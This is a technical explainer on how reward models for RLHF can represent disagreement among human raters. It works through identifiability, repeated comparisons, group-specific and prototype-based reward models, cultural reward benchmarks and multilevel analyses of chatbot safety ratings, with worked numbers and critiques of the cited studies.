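When each rater makes only one comparison, raters who waver produce the same data as raters who firmly disagree, so two equal groups with opposite preferences look like one indifferent population. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it can even be impossible to learn which of two responses, A or B, raters value more on average. If B is worth 3 more than A to half the raters and 1 less to the rest, B is better on average by 1. If B is worth 1 more to half and 3 less to the rest, A is better on average by 1. In both cases half the raters choose A and half choose B, so no method can tell the cases apart from their choices.

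Shirali and colleagues extended this result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry. They also proved that methods that minimise an average loss, as most methods in practical use do, can't reliably estimate the variance of the reward gap across types of rater from anonymous comparisons.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows which further questions would resolve the ambiguity. The table applies the paper's results to three populations.

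| Population | Share picking A | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives different answers on two occasions | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a pick | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half pick A 90% of the time, half 10% of the time | 50% | 50% | 18% | 0% |

Asking the same person twice identifies the third population, and offering a "no preference" option separates the first two. To measure lasting disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues code a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1, and calculate

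lasting disagreement = average product of a rater's two answers − (average answer)²

In the third population, 82% of raters give the same answer twice, so the product of their answers is +1, and 18% switch, so theirs is −1. The average product is 0.64 and the average answer is 0, so lasting disagreement is 0.64. In the other two populations it is 0. Half of this measure always equals the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which a rater switches answers, which here is 50% − 18% = 32%.

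The calculation assumes that a rater's second answer depends on their preferences, not on their first answer. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it would make lasting disagreement look larger than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, where this can't happen.

### How many comparisons per rater?

Two comparisons per rater are enough to estimate how much raters differ, provided the data link the two. The link can be an arbitrary code and needn't reveal who the rater is. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict both answers from the same person, and use it to estimate the variance of the reward gap:

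variance ≈ (share who would pick A twice − (share who pick A)²) / (slope of the logistic curve at the average gap)²

The two comparisons used for training can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the model must then generalise to the case where the two comparisons are the same. The formula is also approximate and works best when disagreement is mild. For two equal-sized groups that pick A 60% and 40% of the time, it gives a variance of 0.16, which is correct. For groups that pick A 90% and 10% of the time, it gives 2.6, but the true variance is 4.8.

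How much raters differ doesn't determine what groups they form. Suppose 32% of raters always pick A, 32% always pick B and 36% pick at random. Lasting disagreement is again 0.64, and sets of two or three answers from each rater look exactly as they do with the 90% and 10% groups. The data differ only when each rater gives at least four answers. A developer who assumes exactly two groups can recover their sizes and rates from three answers per rater to the same question, because there are three unknowns. Each additional group requires two more answers per rater.

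In practice, raters compare many different responses, which can take the place of repetition. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes an algorithm that sorts raters into Bradley–Terry types after each has made a few comparisons. When raters outnumber items, the number of comparisons needed from each rater grows with the square of the number of types, but only slowly with the number of raters or items. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, report an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way comparisons may not be enough to separate subpopulations, and that developers may need feedback on three or more responses at a time. PRISM provides such feedback in its opening turns, where a rater scores up to four responses.

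The rule that single comparisons can't reveal groups has one exception. If there are exactly two types of rater and each follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that the types are generically identifiable from pooled comparisons of all pairs of five or more items. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) defines "generically identifiable" to mean that the values can be recovered except in a set of cases with measure zero. Four items are too few because they give only six pairwise percentages for seven unknowns, while five items give ten percentages for nine unknowns.

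This works because a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models usually produces percentages that no single Bradley–Terry model can match. But anything else that makes people depart from the Bradley–Terry formula could also produce a mismatch, and the method would count it as evidence of a second type. Preference datasets also rarely contain all ten comparisons among five responses to a prompt, and even more rarely repeat each comparison enough times to estimate the percentages precisely.

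### What the independence assumption discards

Both 2023 models treat the rewards of the two responses as independent. The mean-and-variance formula adds the two variances with no term for correlation, and the categorical formula multiplies the two probabilities. This is in effect the same as having one random rater value A and another value B, although the same person judged both.

Suppose A and B have mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1 across raters. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.95, because some raters like both responses and others dislike both, 94% of raters prefer A. If the correlation is −0.95, because raters who like one response dislike the other, only 60% prefer A. The independent model predicts 64% in both cases. To fit the 94%, it would have to keep the means and cut both standard deviations to about 0.22, or make some equivalent change.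 It would then imply that raters nearly agree about each response, when they differ widely about both.

Adding a different constant to each rater's rewards would widen the true distributions without changing any of their choices. The independence assumption, rather than the data, determines how wide each fitted distribution is, so its width is not a direct estimate of how much people differ about that response.

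The assumption also discards the pattern that would reveal groups, which is the correlation between a rater's choices across prompts. Suppose there are two prompts, each with a detailed and a brief response, and two equal groups of raters. One group picks the detailed response 90% of the time and the other 10%. Then 41% of raters pick the detailed response both times, 41% pick the brief one both times and 18% switch. A model that makes a fresh random draw for every comparison predicts 25%, 25% and 50%. Its loss scores each comparison separately, so adding rater IDs to the dataset would make no difference. The correlation that Zhang, Wang and colleagues added doesn't solve this, because it applies within one pair of responses and doesn't link a rater's choices across prompts.

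### What to do with a wide distribution

A wide distribution is a reason to look more closely at a response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used their classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark for language models, by how divisive their responses were, then read the top 50. For 21 of these prompts, the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse. Eight were ambiguous, and only those could be fixed by rewriting.

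The width alone doesn't reveal the cause. The same researchers examined contested pairs by hand and found differences over length in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and factual or other errors in 14% and 24%. A preference for short answers may be a lasting trait of the rater, while missing an error may be a one-time lapse. Features of the text can also affect estimates of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale for preference gaps but doesn't assume that the scale measures label noise. It reports that variation in response length can affect the scale even when the strength of preference is unchanged.

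Caution is often reasonable when a response might be harmful, but it can also hurt minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it is worth 3 to the 20% of applicants with low incomes and −0.1 to everyone else, and omitting it is worth 0. Mentioning the grant is better on average, by 0.52. But if a system models these values as a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the 1st percentile is about −2.4. A system that ranks responses by their 1st percentile would therefore omit the grant, because it treats the variance created by a large benefit to a few people as a risk.

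More data can show which kind of disagreement is present. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary anonymous picks for most comparisons, and adding repeated answers from the same raters and a "no preference" option for a smaller set. If many raters have no preference, the developer should ask further questions or hold back from choosing. If lasting disagreement is high, personalisation may help. If few raters lack a preference and lasting disagreement is low, averaging is reasonable. Asking 100 raters twice about one pair would estimate lasting disagreement with a standard error of about 0.08 if its true value were 0.64. Showing that countries or age groups differ would also require group labels, because repeated answers show only that individuals differ.

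## How do neural reward models condition on a rater or a group?

If developers record who made each judgement, they can train a neural network to learn how people's preferences differ. This rater-conditioned model takes the rater's identity, group or past choices as input, along with the prompt and response. A mixed-effects model learns only the weights on its features, but a neural network can also learn the features themselves, so its designers have to decide which parts of the network are shared by everyone and which differ between people or groups.

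This makes "shared" ambiguous, because two groups can share every feature and still have opposite preferences. Suppose a network learns to measure response length, and group A has a weight of +1 on length while group B has −1. Both groups use the same network, but their shared component, the average of their weights, is zero. Most rater-conditioned designs share features, and a developer who wants the shared component has to calculate it afterwards.

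### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, share almost nothing between groups. They fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, which amounts to no pooling between groups and complete pooling within them. If the data don't record the groups, the developer chooses how many there should be, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps:

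1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices together. If one model gives a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the products are 0.34 and 0.14, so the rater joins the first model's group.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now assigned to it.

In a test with 60 training raters, 30 of each type, this procedure sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 simulated the raters by following written descriptions of what each type preferred. Real groups are unlikely to be so distinct.

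After fitting the rewards, the developer still has to train one language model for groups that want different things. Chakraborty and colleagues use the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. At each training step, they find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

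They first measured what a single pooled reward does as one group becomes rarer in the data:

| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the pooled reward's loss of accuracy on the minority's choices occurs by the time the majority is twice as large as the minority. At that ratio, it already predicts those choices slightly worse than chance.

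GPT-4 then judged the trained language models' responses to 50 prompts against those of the untrained model. By the standards of one minority group, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on a pooled reward at 10 to 1. Two other minority groups gained about 10 percentage points each.

These comparisons probably overstate how well MaxMin-RLHF works. Each pair of groups has only one MaxMin-RLHF result, and the 60 training raters were evenly split, so its reward models apparently had plenty of data from both groups. The three groups gained 8, 2 and 3 points over a pooled reward also fitted to an even mix, but a win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points.

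Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward. The bound grows with the average difference between that group's preferences and everyone else's. It holds for two groups but can fail for three. If three equal-sized groups pick response A 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the pooled share is 50%, so the pooled reward matches the middle group's own reward, even though that group's preferences differ from those of both other groups.

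A more practical difficulty with the max–min rule is that raters' comparisons don't reveal which group is worst off. If group A's average reward is 0.2 and group B's is 0.9, the rule trains the language model for group A. Adding 1 to all of group A's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but group B then has the lower average, so the rule trains for group B instead. The developer has to choose a convention, such as setting each group's average reward for the original language model's responses to zero. Even then, differences in how consistently the groups answer can distort the comparison between groups.

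### A common layer for small groups

Separate reward models also need enough data from every group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments with smaller and smaller minorities. The majority preferred positive film reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. They report that MaxMin-RLHF's results for the minority came close to those for the majority only when the minority share was at least about 20%.

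That figure comes from one simulated dataset and isn't a general threshold. The number of comparisons from a group matters more than the group's share of the data, so 1% of a million comparisons is far more informative than 20% of a thousand.

Mukherjee and colleagues respond by adding a layer that all groups use. The layer holds K "traits", each of which is a full set of weights on the features, and a group's weights are a mixture of them:

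group's weights = w₁ × trait 1 + … + w_K × trait K

The mixing proportions w₁ to w_K can't be negative and must add up to 1. They are the only thing that differs between groups.

The earlier example with two features, answering the question and giving warnings, fits this form. Let trait 1 be (1.0, 1.0) and trait 2 be (1.0, −0.2). A group that mixes them 75 to 25 has weights of (1.0, 0.7), and a group that mixes them 25 to 75 has (1.0, 0.1). If these are the only groups, the shared component has weights of (1.0, 0.4), and the first group's weight on warnings is 0.3 higher while the second's is 0.3 lower. The traits are not shared values, since each describes a possible group.

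In the experiments, simulated minorities made up 1% to 20% of the data. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise text, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% conciseness. For school maths problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted short answers and the minority wanted long explanations in a Socratic style. The table shows the trained language models' scores under the minority's true standard. The last row shows the scores of a language model trained directly on the true rewards.

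| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On reviews, the common layer helped at every minority share. It helped the majority too, raising its score from 0.445 to 0.693 when the minority share was 1%. On maths, the common layer helped at minority shares up to 10%, but separate rewards did better from 15%. This is roughly how partial pooling should behave.

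But the maths results are erratic. SharedRep-RLHF's minority score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share of the data grew twentyfold, and MaxMin-RLHF did worse at a 5% share than at 1%. The reported margins of error, between 0.002 and 0.004, are much too small to explain this. Repeated training runs would probably vary by more than that, so I would not put much weight on the point where the two methods' scores cross.

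A third experiment used conversations with an assistant. The minority wanted only helpfulness, and the majority weighted helpfulness at 30% and harmlessness at 70%. With a minority share of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. This is a worse result by the max–min rule that both methods follow, because the majority was the worse-off group.

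It is also unclear why the common layer helps. Every experiment had two groups, and K was 2 for the reviews and conversations and 16 for maths. Two traits are enough to give two groups any weights, because each trait can be one group's weights. If the network underneath is frozen and training runs until the fit is as good as possible, the result is the same as fitting each group separately. The benefit must then come from the training process. Mukherjee and colleagues trained for only three to five passes through the data, and the majority's many comparisons may have made the common layer useful before the minority's few comparisons had much effect. In that case the amount of sharing depends more on the length of training than on K.

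For the same reason, their theoretical guarantee looks too optimistic. It bounds every group's error by an amount that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. Other groups' comparisons can help estimate the traits, but a group's mixing proportions have to come from its own comparisons, and one comparison isn't enough to estimate them.

### Inferring a rater from a few choices

A model doesn't need group labels if it can infer a rater's preferences from their past choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks. An encoder converts a handful of a rater's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z. A reward network then takes z, the prompt and the response as input. Both networks are the same for everyone, and only z varies. The data must include several comparisons from the same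 rater, but don't need any information about who the rater is.

The encoder returns a probability distribution over z, since a few choices leave room for doubt. Training maximises the average of

log P(rater's choice | z) − KL(encoder's distribution for z, prior)

The first term rewards correct predictions of another choice by the same rater. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a prior shared by all raters. The prior therefore has an effect similar to shrinkage, keeping raters near a common centre unless their choices are evidence for moving them.

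The strength of this pull follows from the formula. Suppose z is a single number whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder returns a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a rater, the penalty is 0.82. If the model would otherwise assign 50% probability to each outcome of a comparison, z can reduce the loss on that comparison by at most log 2, or 0.69, which is less than the penalty.

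A hierarchical Bayesian model would apply the penalty once per rater and weigh it against the improvement in fit across all of that rater's choices, so the pull would weaken as data accumulated. The objective above applies the full penalty to each predicted choice, so more choices don't weaken the pull in the same way. Developers who use this kind of objective often multiply the penalty by a number below 1, which then controls the amount of sharing, much as λ does in a ridge penalty.

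A developer could define the shared component as either the reward at the centre of the prior or the average reward over all values of z. These are equal if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but they generally differ in a neural network.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on preferences they constructed. In the Pets data, two simulated raters agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about the middle two. In the other data, each simulated rater cared about one quality of a response, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives held-out pairwise accuracy. The underlying language model is GPT-2 in every column except the last.

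| Reward model | Pets, contested pairs | Pets, all pairs | Two types of rater | Four types | Two types, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 63.3% | 94.9% | 49.8% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Distributional | 70.6% | 95.0% | 49.6% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Variational | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

Pooled models did poorly with two types of rater partly because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the raters agreed. On the remaining pairs, any model without information about the rater can do little better than chance. Between two and eight answers were often enough to tell the types apart, although accuracy dropped a good deal with four types. The distributional model can detect that a response is contested, but not which side a given rater is on.

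The encoder tolerates some random errors in a rater's answers. Its predictions were still better than those of the earlier methods when a quarter of the answers were flipped at random, but fell to the level of the pooled model when half were flipped. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions that would reveal most about z halved the number needed for the same performance.

Poddar and colleagues also found that different values of z produced rewards on very different scales, which made it hard to train one system on all of them. They replaced the reward with the predicted probability that the rater would prefer a response to other responses in the data. This probability always lies between 0 and 1 and is in effect a separate Borda count for each rater. It removes the arbitrary constants that cause problems for the max–min rule, but like any Borda count it depends on which other responses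 are in the data.

Their main caveat is that realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale, so they built their own. The tests therefore show that the encoder can find types of rater known to be in the data, but they give little evidence about how it handles people whose preferences are mild or don't fall into types.

### Placing raters among prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater as a mixture of K prototypes. As in SharedRep-RLHF, the mixing proportions are nonnegative and add up to 1, but in PAL each rater has their own. The model learns the prototypes from all raters' data, along with a common mapping of responses into a space where similar ones are close together. To add a new rater, the developer freezes the prototypes and the mapping and estimates only that rater's K proportions.

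In PAL-A, one of PAL's two variants, each prototype is an ideal point, and a response has a higher reward the closer it is to the rater's ideal. Suppose only length matters, and the prototypes are at 100 and 300 words. A rater who weights them 25% and 75% has an ideal of 250 words. In units of 100 words, a 200-word response is 0.5 away and a 350-word response is 1 away. The squared distances are 0.25 and 1, so the reward gap is 0.75 and the rater picks the shorter response 68% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. A simple weight on length could not express a preference for medium-length answers.

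In PAL-B, each prototype is a direction that depends on the prompt, and the reward measures how well the response aligns with the rater's mixture of directions. A prototype can therefore favour detail in answers about medicine and brevity in answers about the weather. The rater's reward is the average of the prototypes' rewards, weighted by the rater's proportions. If the difference in reward between two responses is 1.5 under one prototype and −0.5 under another, it is 1.0 for a rater with proportions of 75% and 25%. The shared component is easy to calculate in this variant from the average proportions across raters.

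Because the model represents every rater as a mixture of prototypes, it can't represent anyone more extreme than the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it won't generalise to new raters who fall outside the prototypes' range. More data from such a rater won't fix this, whereas it would eventually remove the error caused by shrinkage.

The published tests include both constructed and real disagreement:

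| Data | Source of disagreement | PAL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, known raters | Built in: long or short | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| Summaries, new raters | Built in: long or short | 91.6% | 55.4% |
| Images with colour filters | Built in: red or blue | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| Images, Pick-a-Pic | Real raters | 70.0% | 68.0% |

PAL's gain is large for new raters because it received ten comparisons from each of them, while the alternatives treated all new raters alike. The gain therefore reflects the benefit of adapting to a new person at all more than the benefit of using prototypes to do it. For known raters, where the strongest alternative also personalises, PAL leads by less than 2 points.

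Pick-a-Pic is the only dataset in the table whose disagreements came from people. The improvement there was not due to personalisation, since Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the previous best method even with K = 1, which is complete pooling. They suspect that the data contain little disagreement, because raters for preference datasets often follow strict rubrics and a few people often supply much of the data. If raters follow a rubric, a model fitted to their choices may find a large shared component that reflects the rubric rather than their shared values.

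PAL also has a more plausible guarantee than SharedRep-RLHF. With enough raters, the excess error for a known rater falls roughly as √(K/m), where m is the number of comparisons per rater. The number of comparisons needed per rater is then proportional to K, which might be 2 or 5, rather than to the embedding's length, which might be 1,000. But the guarantee requires the number of raters to be on the order of the square of the embedding's length, or about a million for an embedding of 1,000 numbers if we ignore constants. That many raters may not be necessary, but the theorem alone can't justify using PAL on a dataset the size of PRISM, which has 1,500.

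Other designs put the shared part elsewhere in the network. Low-rank adapters are pairs of small matrices that developers add to a frozen language model and train in place of its own weights. All raters can share the first matrix while each has their own second one, and the size of the matrices limits how many ways raters can differ. Designs such as LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition learn reward features that all raters share and give each rater separate weights on them. This is close to a mixed-effects model with learned features, but it need not include the assumption that raters' weights vary around a common centre.

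### Naming the group in the prompt

The simplest way to condition a reward model is to write the group into the prompt, for example by saying that the user lives in Thailand. All groups then share all the parameters, and the network has no separate shared component and no limit on how far groups can depart from one. When there are few judgements from Thai raters, partial pooling relies on the average across groups, whereas a prompted language model may rely on what people have written about Thailand.

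*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well existing reward models judge responses for ten cultures, each with its own language. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 items on everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language. In each item, the reward model must pick the one appropriate response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

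A large language model that judges responses in words had the best overall score, 76.5%. The best standard reward model, which outputs a single number, scored 73.0%. Reward models did consistently well on safety. Values were the hardest subject, and accuracy on them varied considerably between cultures.

A reward model can score well without understanding the culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as linguistic patterns and explicit cultural labels, than on cultural content when scoring responses. Such a model might give a response a higher score for mentioning Thailand, regardless of the advice that followed. A developer can check for this by changing only the label, or by rewriting the advice and keeping the label. The first change should have little effect on the score, and the second should have a large one.

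The problem matters in practice because it carries over to language models trained with these reward models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. They found that the reward models' accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the language models' results on tests of cultural knowledge and relevance, while accuracy on a translated general-purpose benchmark accounted for less than 10%. They also trained reward models to write criteria suited to the culture before giving a verdict, and report that this reduced the influence of surface features.

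However, CARB can't show whether naming a culture recovers the preferences of its people. Language models wrote the appropriate responses with the help of reference material about the right culture, and the others from mismatched material. The questions on values come from the World Values Survey, in which people from the same country often disagree. An item with one correct answer per culture ignores this disagreement and treats everyone in that culture as a single group.

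### What sets the amount of sharing?

Mixed-effects and Bayesian models estimate the amount of sharing from the data. Neural designs mostly leave it to settings that the developer chooses:

| Design | Shared part | What varies | What sets the amount of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | The starting language model | A whole reward model per group | The number of groups |
| SharedRep-RLHF | A layer of K traits | Each group's mixture | K and the length of training |
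| Variational preference learning | The encoder and reward network | Each rater's z | The prior, the weight on the penalty and the size of z |
| PAL | The mapping and K prototypes | Each rater's mixture | K, chosen by cross-validation |
| Shared adapters | One matrix of each adapter | The other matrix | The size of the matrices |
| Learned reward features | The features | Each rater's weights | The number of features and any penalty on the weights |
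| Group named in the prompt | All the parameters | The text of the prompt | No explicit setting |

PAL's settings come closest to being determined by data, since the developer tries several values of K and keeps the one that best predicts held-out choices. Developers could choose the settings of the other designs the same way. Variational preference learning learns from data how far to move each rater, but only within limits set by the penalty.

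Even a well-chosen K can't replace the between-group variance τ², which describes how far apart raters typically are. K only limits the number of ways they can differ. For example, a PAL model might have two prototypes, with nearly all known raters close to the second. If a new rater makes four choices that all fit the first prototype slightly better, the best-fitting mixture is 100% of the first prototype, just as it would be after a hundred such choices. A partially pooled estimate would stay near the other raters after four choices and move away from them as the evidence grew.

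Developers could combine the two approaches by learning the prototypes or features with a neural network and fitting a mixed-effects model to the raters' weights on them. The shrinkage weight would then apply to new raters, and the average would clearly represent the shared component for the raters in the sample.

A small number of prototypes, K, is weak evidence that people agree when each rater has supplied few comparisons. Cross-validation may then settle on one or two prototypes because the data can't support more. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, PAL identified the true number of prototypes more accurately when each rater had supplied more comparisons. Predictive accuracy alone can't establish whether the resulting clusters correspond to real groups of people.

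## Who counts as a group, and what if the boundaries are wrong?

A group component needs a rule for which raters belong together. Developers usually group raters who gave the same survey answer for age, gender or country. They can also group raters by their choices, as some neural reward models do. A hierarchical model will split disagreement into a group part and an individual part under any grouping rule, so its output is little help in detecting a bad one.

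### What a group label assumes

In the Bayesian models described earlier, members of a group are interchangeable until they have made some choices. A young lawyer in Mumbai and a retired farmer in Punjab, both labeled "India", start with the same predicted weights, India's average. The models allow them to differ but treat the difference as random, so any systematic difference between lawyers and farmers ends up in their personal components.

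Many models also assume that every group has the same internal variance. Suppose the weights on warnings have a variance of 0.04 among the members of one group and 0.64 among the members of another. A single estimate for both groups would be about 0.34. For a rater with 16 comparisons and a sampling variance of 0.25, the shrinkage weight would then be 0.58 in either group. It should be 0.14 in the uniform group, where most of the apparent differences between members are noise, and 0.72 in the diverse group.

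Most people belong to several groups. Regions nest within countries, so a model can shrink a region's estimate towards its country's, and the country's towards the overall average. Gender and country cross, because every country has women and men. The simplest model for crossed groups adds a term for gender to a term for country, which forces the gap between women and men to be the same in every country. A model with interactions lets each combination depart from that sum, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight racial categories, two genders, three age bands and three levels of education make 144 combinations.

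Wu and Bodhwani point out that the meaning of a demographic label can also shift between surveys and social settings, as it does for "ethnicity" across the countries in Community Alignment. A model that combines two datasets under one label assumes that the label refers to the same kind of people in both.

### An invented example of a misplaced boundary

Suppose raters fall into two equal groups, A and B. The average weight that raters place on warnings is 1.0 in group A and −0.2 in group B, and the variance within each group is 0.04. The variance across all raters is then 0.40, of which 0.36 is between the groups. The developer doesn't know about these groups and divides the raters into young and old instead.

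| Share of the young in group A, and of the old in group B | Average weight, young | Average weight, old | Variance between age groups | Variance within age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The total variance is 0.40 in every row. As the boundary gets worse, the model moves more of the real group differences into the personal component. At 70%, the developer's groups appear to account for 14% of the variance, although the right groups account for 90%. The shared weight stays at 0.4 throughout, so the misplaced boundary doesn't distort the average here. But it makes the groups look alike, which a developer could mistake for evidence that they have the same values.

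The mistake matters most for raters with few comparisons, whose estimates depend heavily on the group average. For example, an old rater in group A might have a true weight of 1.0 and 16 comparisons. With the right groups, the model shrinks this rater's estimate towards 1.0. With age groups at 70%, it shrinks the estimate towards 0.16, giving about 0.65 on average. An old rater with no comparisons gets a predicted weight of 0.16, which fits almost no old raters, because most are near −0.2 and the rest are near 1.0. Two humps like this in the distribution of personal components are a sign that the model is missing a group.

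### Safety ratings from 252 people

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted Bayesian multilevel (hierarchical) models to judgements of whether a chatbot's answers were safe. In their data, 252 people gave 101,286 ratings to 1,340 conversations in which users had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each rater answered a list of questions about possible harms, and a single "unsafe" answer made the whole rating unsafe.

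The ratings came in three phases. In the first two, raters in the US and India judged the same 990 conversations. In the third, 104 US raters, balanced by race, gender and age, judged 350 other conversations. The third phase's counts match those of DICES-350, part of a public dataset that *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents as a resource for studying how safety ratings vary with demographics.

Each model gives every rating a hidden score, and two cut-offs divide the scores into safe, unsure and unsafe. The null model builds the score from an overall level, an offset for the rater and an offset for the conversation. In a mixed-effects reward model, the rater's offset would be a personal component and the other two parts would be shared. The additive model adds group components for race or ethnicity, gender, age and education, plus a term for the phase. The intersectional model also lets the effects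 of gender, age, education and phase differ by race.

| Model | Total variance explained | Explained by fixed effects | Predictive score (ELPD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0.588 | 0 | −56,412 |
| Additive | 0.604 | 0.281 | −47,374 |
| Intersectional | 0.604 | 0.297 | −47,349 |

The expected log predictive density (ELPD) is the sum of the log probabilities that a model would give to new ratings. When models are compared on the same ratings, a score closer to zero is better.

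The null model probably used more ratings than the others. Forty-four raters gave no race or ethnicity, and regression software normally drops rows with a missing predictor. The null model has no demographic predictors, so it could keep those rows. The score is a sum over ratings, and each extra rating moves it further from zero. The additive model's score is 84% of the null model's, and 83% of the raters reported their race or ethnicity. Missing rows could therefore account for nearly all of the 9,000-point gap between the two scores, which makes the gap very weak evidence about whether demographics improve prediction.

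The additive and intersectional models need the same information, so their scores should be comparable. The scores differ by 25 points over tens of thousands of ratings, and Homan and colleagues conclude that the models predict about equally well.

The total variance explained hardly changes because the null model's rater offsets already capture any lasting difference between raters. Demographic terms can mainly reclassify part of that difference as belonging to groups. The fixed effects' share of 0.28 to 0.30 may overstate how much they reclassify, because it includes the phase, which isn't a trait of the rater. If group membership explained much of the variation between raters, adding demographic terms should also have reduced the spread among rater offsets. On the scale Homan and colleagues print, that spread was 2.33 in the null model, 2.46 in the additive model and 2.25 in the intersectional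 one. The missing rows make this comparison less reliable too, but it gives no sign of a large shift from personal to group components.

A second set of models used only the conversations that experts had graded from benign to extreme. Letting each rater react differently to the severity of harm improved the ELPD by 39 points. Adding the interactions with race instead improved it by 6 points, and adding them on top of the individual reactions improved it by 4. Individual differences in sensitivity to harm seem to matter more than differences between combinations of groups, though Homan and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

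### What the intersections show

An intersectional model adds interactions between race and gender, so the gap between women and men can differ by race. Homan and colleagues present effects as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that women are more likely than men to report a problem. Their additive model gives 1.25 for every race. Multiplying the estimates from their intersectional model gives 1.27 for White raters, 0.59 for East Asian raters and 1.99 for South Asian raters. Because they describe the model as a probit, these figures aren't strictly odds ratios, and their direction and order are more informative than their exact size.

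The evidence is stronger for the East Asian gap, which differs from the White gap by a factor of 0.47 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.93). For South Asian raters the factor is 1.56, but the interval (0.87 to 2.83) includes no difference. In both models, younger raters were more likely to report a problem. Age was the clearest demographic effect.

Homan and colleagues say the effects of race emerge only in combination with other factors. Their additive model doesn't support this, since its intervals exclude 1 for East Asian raters (0.53), Indigenous raters (2.27) and South Asian raters (3.08), compared with White raters. In the intersectional model, the coefficient for a race describes only the members who are in the reference category for everything else, such as men in the first phase, so it can be close to 1 even if the race as a whole differs.

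In the same estimates, the effects for East Asian and South Asian raters go in opposite directions. A developer who combined these raters into one "Asian" group would hide that difference. Weighted by the number of raters, the combined group's odds ratio would be about 1.7, which describes neither group accurately.

Even "South Asian" may not mean the same thing throughout the data. The first phase included raters in India, while the third included only people in the US. Between these phases, South Asian raters' reports of problems rose more steeply than White raters' reports, by a factor of 3.3. Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour may be more sensitive to unsafe content, which was more common in the third phase. But none of their models includes a term for country, so the change could also reflect a different set of South Asian raters. For the second phase, the interval for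 South Asian raters runs from 0.04 to 25, which suggests that the model had no data from such raters and returned little more than its prior.

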